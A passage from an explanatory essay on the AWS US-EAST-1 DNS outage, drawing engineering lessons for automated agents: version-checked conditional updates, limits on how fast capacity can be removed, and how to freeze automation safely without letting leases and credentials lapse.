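By the time the request arrives, the endpoint points to 145, so Route 53 rejects the request. X must then start again by checking whether its plan is still newer. If X only reads the new value and sends "replace 145 with 110", the bug returns.

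The Enactors already used this technique for the lock, deleting the record only if it still matched what they had last seen. They could have updated the endpoint's pointer the same way. The clean-up could also have begun each batch by checking that the endpoint did not point to the plan it was about to delete. AWS promised to fix the race and add protections against installing incorrect plans, but has not said which method it chose.

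Agents can use conditional updates too. When an agent reads the state of the three servers, the system can return a version number, say 7, which increases with every change. The agent then requests "drain B if the version is still 7". If another agent has since drained A, the version is 8 and the request fails, however long the first agent spent thinking or waiting for approval. Terraform similarly refuses to apply a saved plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since it made the plan.

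The version number has to cover everything the invariant depends on. If each server has its own version, draining A does not change B's, so both requests succeed. This mistake is easy to make because the agent is only changing B. A crash won't change the version either, unless something records the crash.

### Limits on the rate of change

During the recovery, new virtual machines came into service before they had received their network settings. Load balancers therefore failed health checks even when they and the servers behind them were healthy, and AWS's automation removed capacity from service. Engineers stopped this at 16:36 by switching off automatic removal. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

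A limit like this can restrict damage from causes that nobody has predicted. A rule that no single change may remove more than 10% of an endpoint's addresses would have blocked the deletion that emptied DynamoDB's record, whether it came from a race, a typing error or an agent. But the rule alone allows repeated removals, and 22 removals of 10% each would leave fewer than ten of 100 addresses, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. An operator therefore also needs a limit per hour or a minimum number of addresses. The minimum is an ordinary safety invariant, and the hourly limit gives people time to respond before the number of addresses falls that low.

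Making changes less often can also make races less likely. According to Craig Howard, most new DNS plans were for routine changes in capacity or traffic that could have waited, and the race would not have surfaced if the Planner had produced fewer plans. He considers a slow lane for routine changes and a fast lane for emergencies. But operators would rarely use the fast lane, so it might be broken when they needed it. Separate lanes would also leave the race in place, so the system would still need a conditional update.

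### A safe way to freeze

By 12:38 on the day of the outage, AWS had switched off the DNS automation in every region. The engineers didn't yet understand the race, but they knew it could happen in any region. The other regions kept their last working records and continued to serve customers. AWS could not easily add capacity while the automation was off, but it plans capacity weeks or months ahead, so a pause of a few days was acceptable. The team had a validated fix by 22 October, installed it in the first region by 24 October, and had the automation running again in all regions by 28 October.

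Separating the Planner from the Enactors allows a smaller freeze of the same kind. If the Planner or a service it consults fails, it produces no new plan and DNS stays as it is. Stopping an agent could have a similar effect if the agent writes proposals and a separate program applies them, but stopping an agent that issues commands directly may leave a change half-finished.

A freeze preserves whatever state the system is in, including a bad one. In US-EAST-1, switching off the automation after 06:48 would have kept the empty record in place. The three-server upgrade is safe to freeze after any step of the one-at-a-time plan, but if the executor stops while A is out of traffic, the site has no spare until someone puts A back. It is better to let the executor finish the current server before stopping, if that is still safe.

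Some systems also fail when left alone. EC2's leases expired during the outage because nothing renewed them, even though nobody had changed EC2. To freeze agents safely, an operator should find out in advance which leases, certificates and temporary credentials need renewal, and keep those renewals running during the freeze. The switch that freezes the agents should not depend on them or on the program that carries out their plans, since either may have failed.
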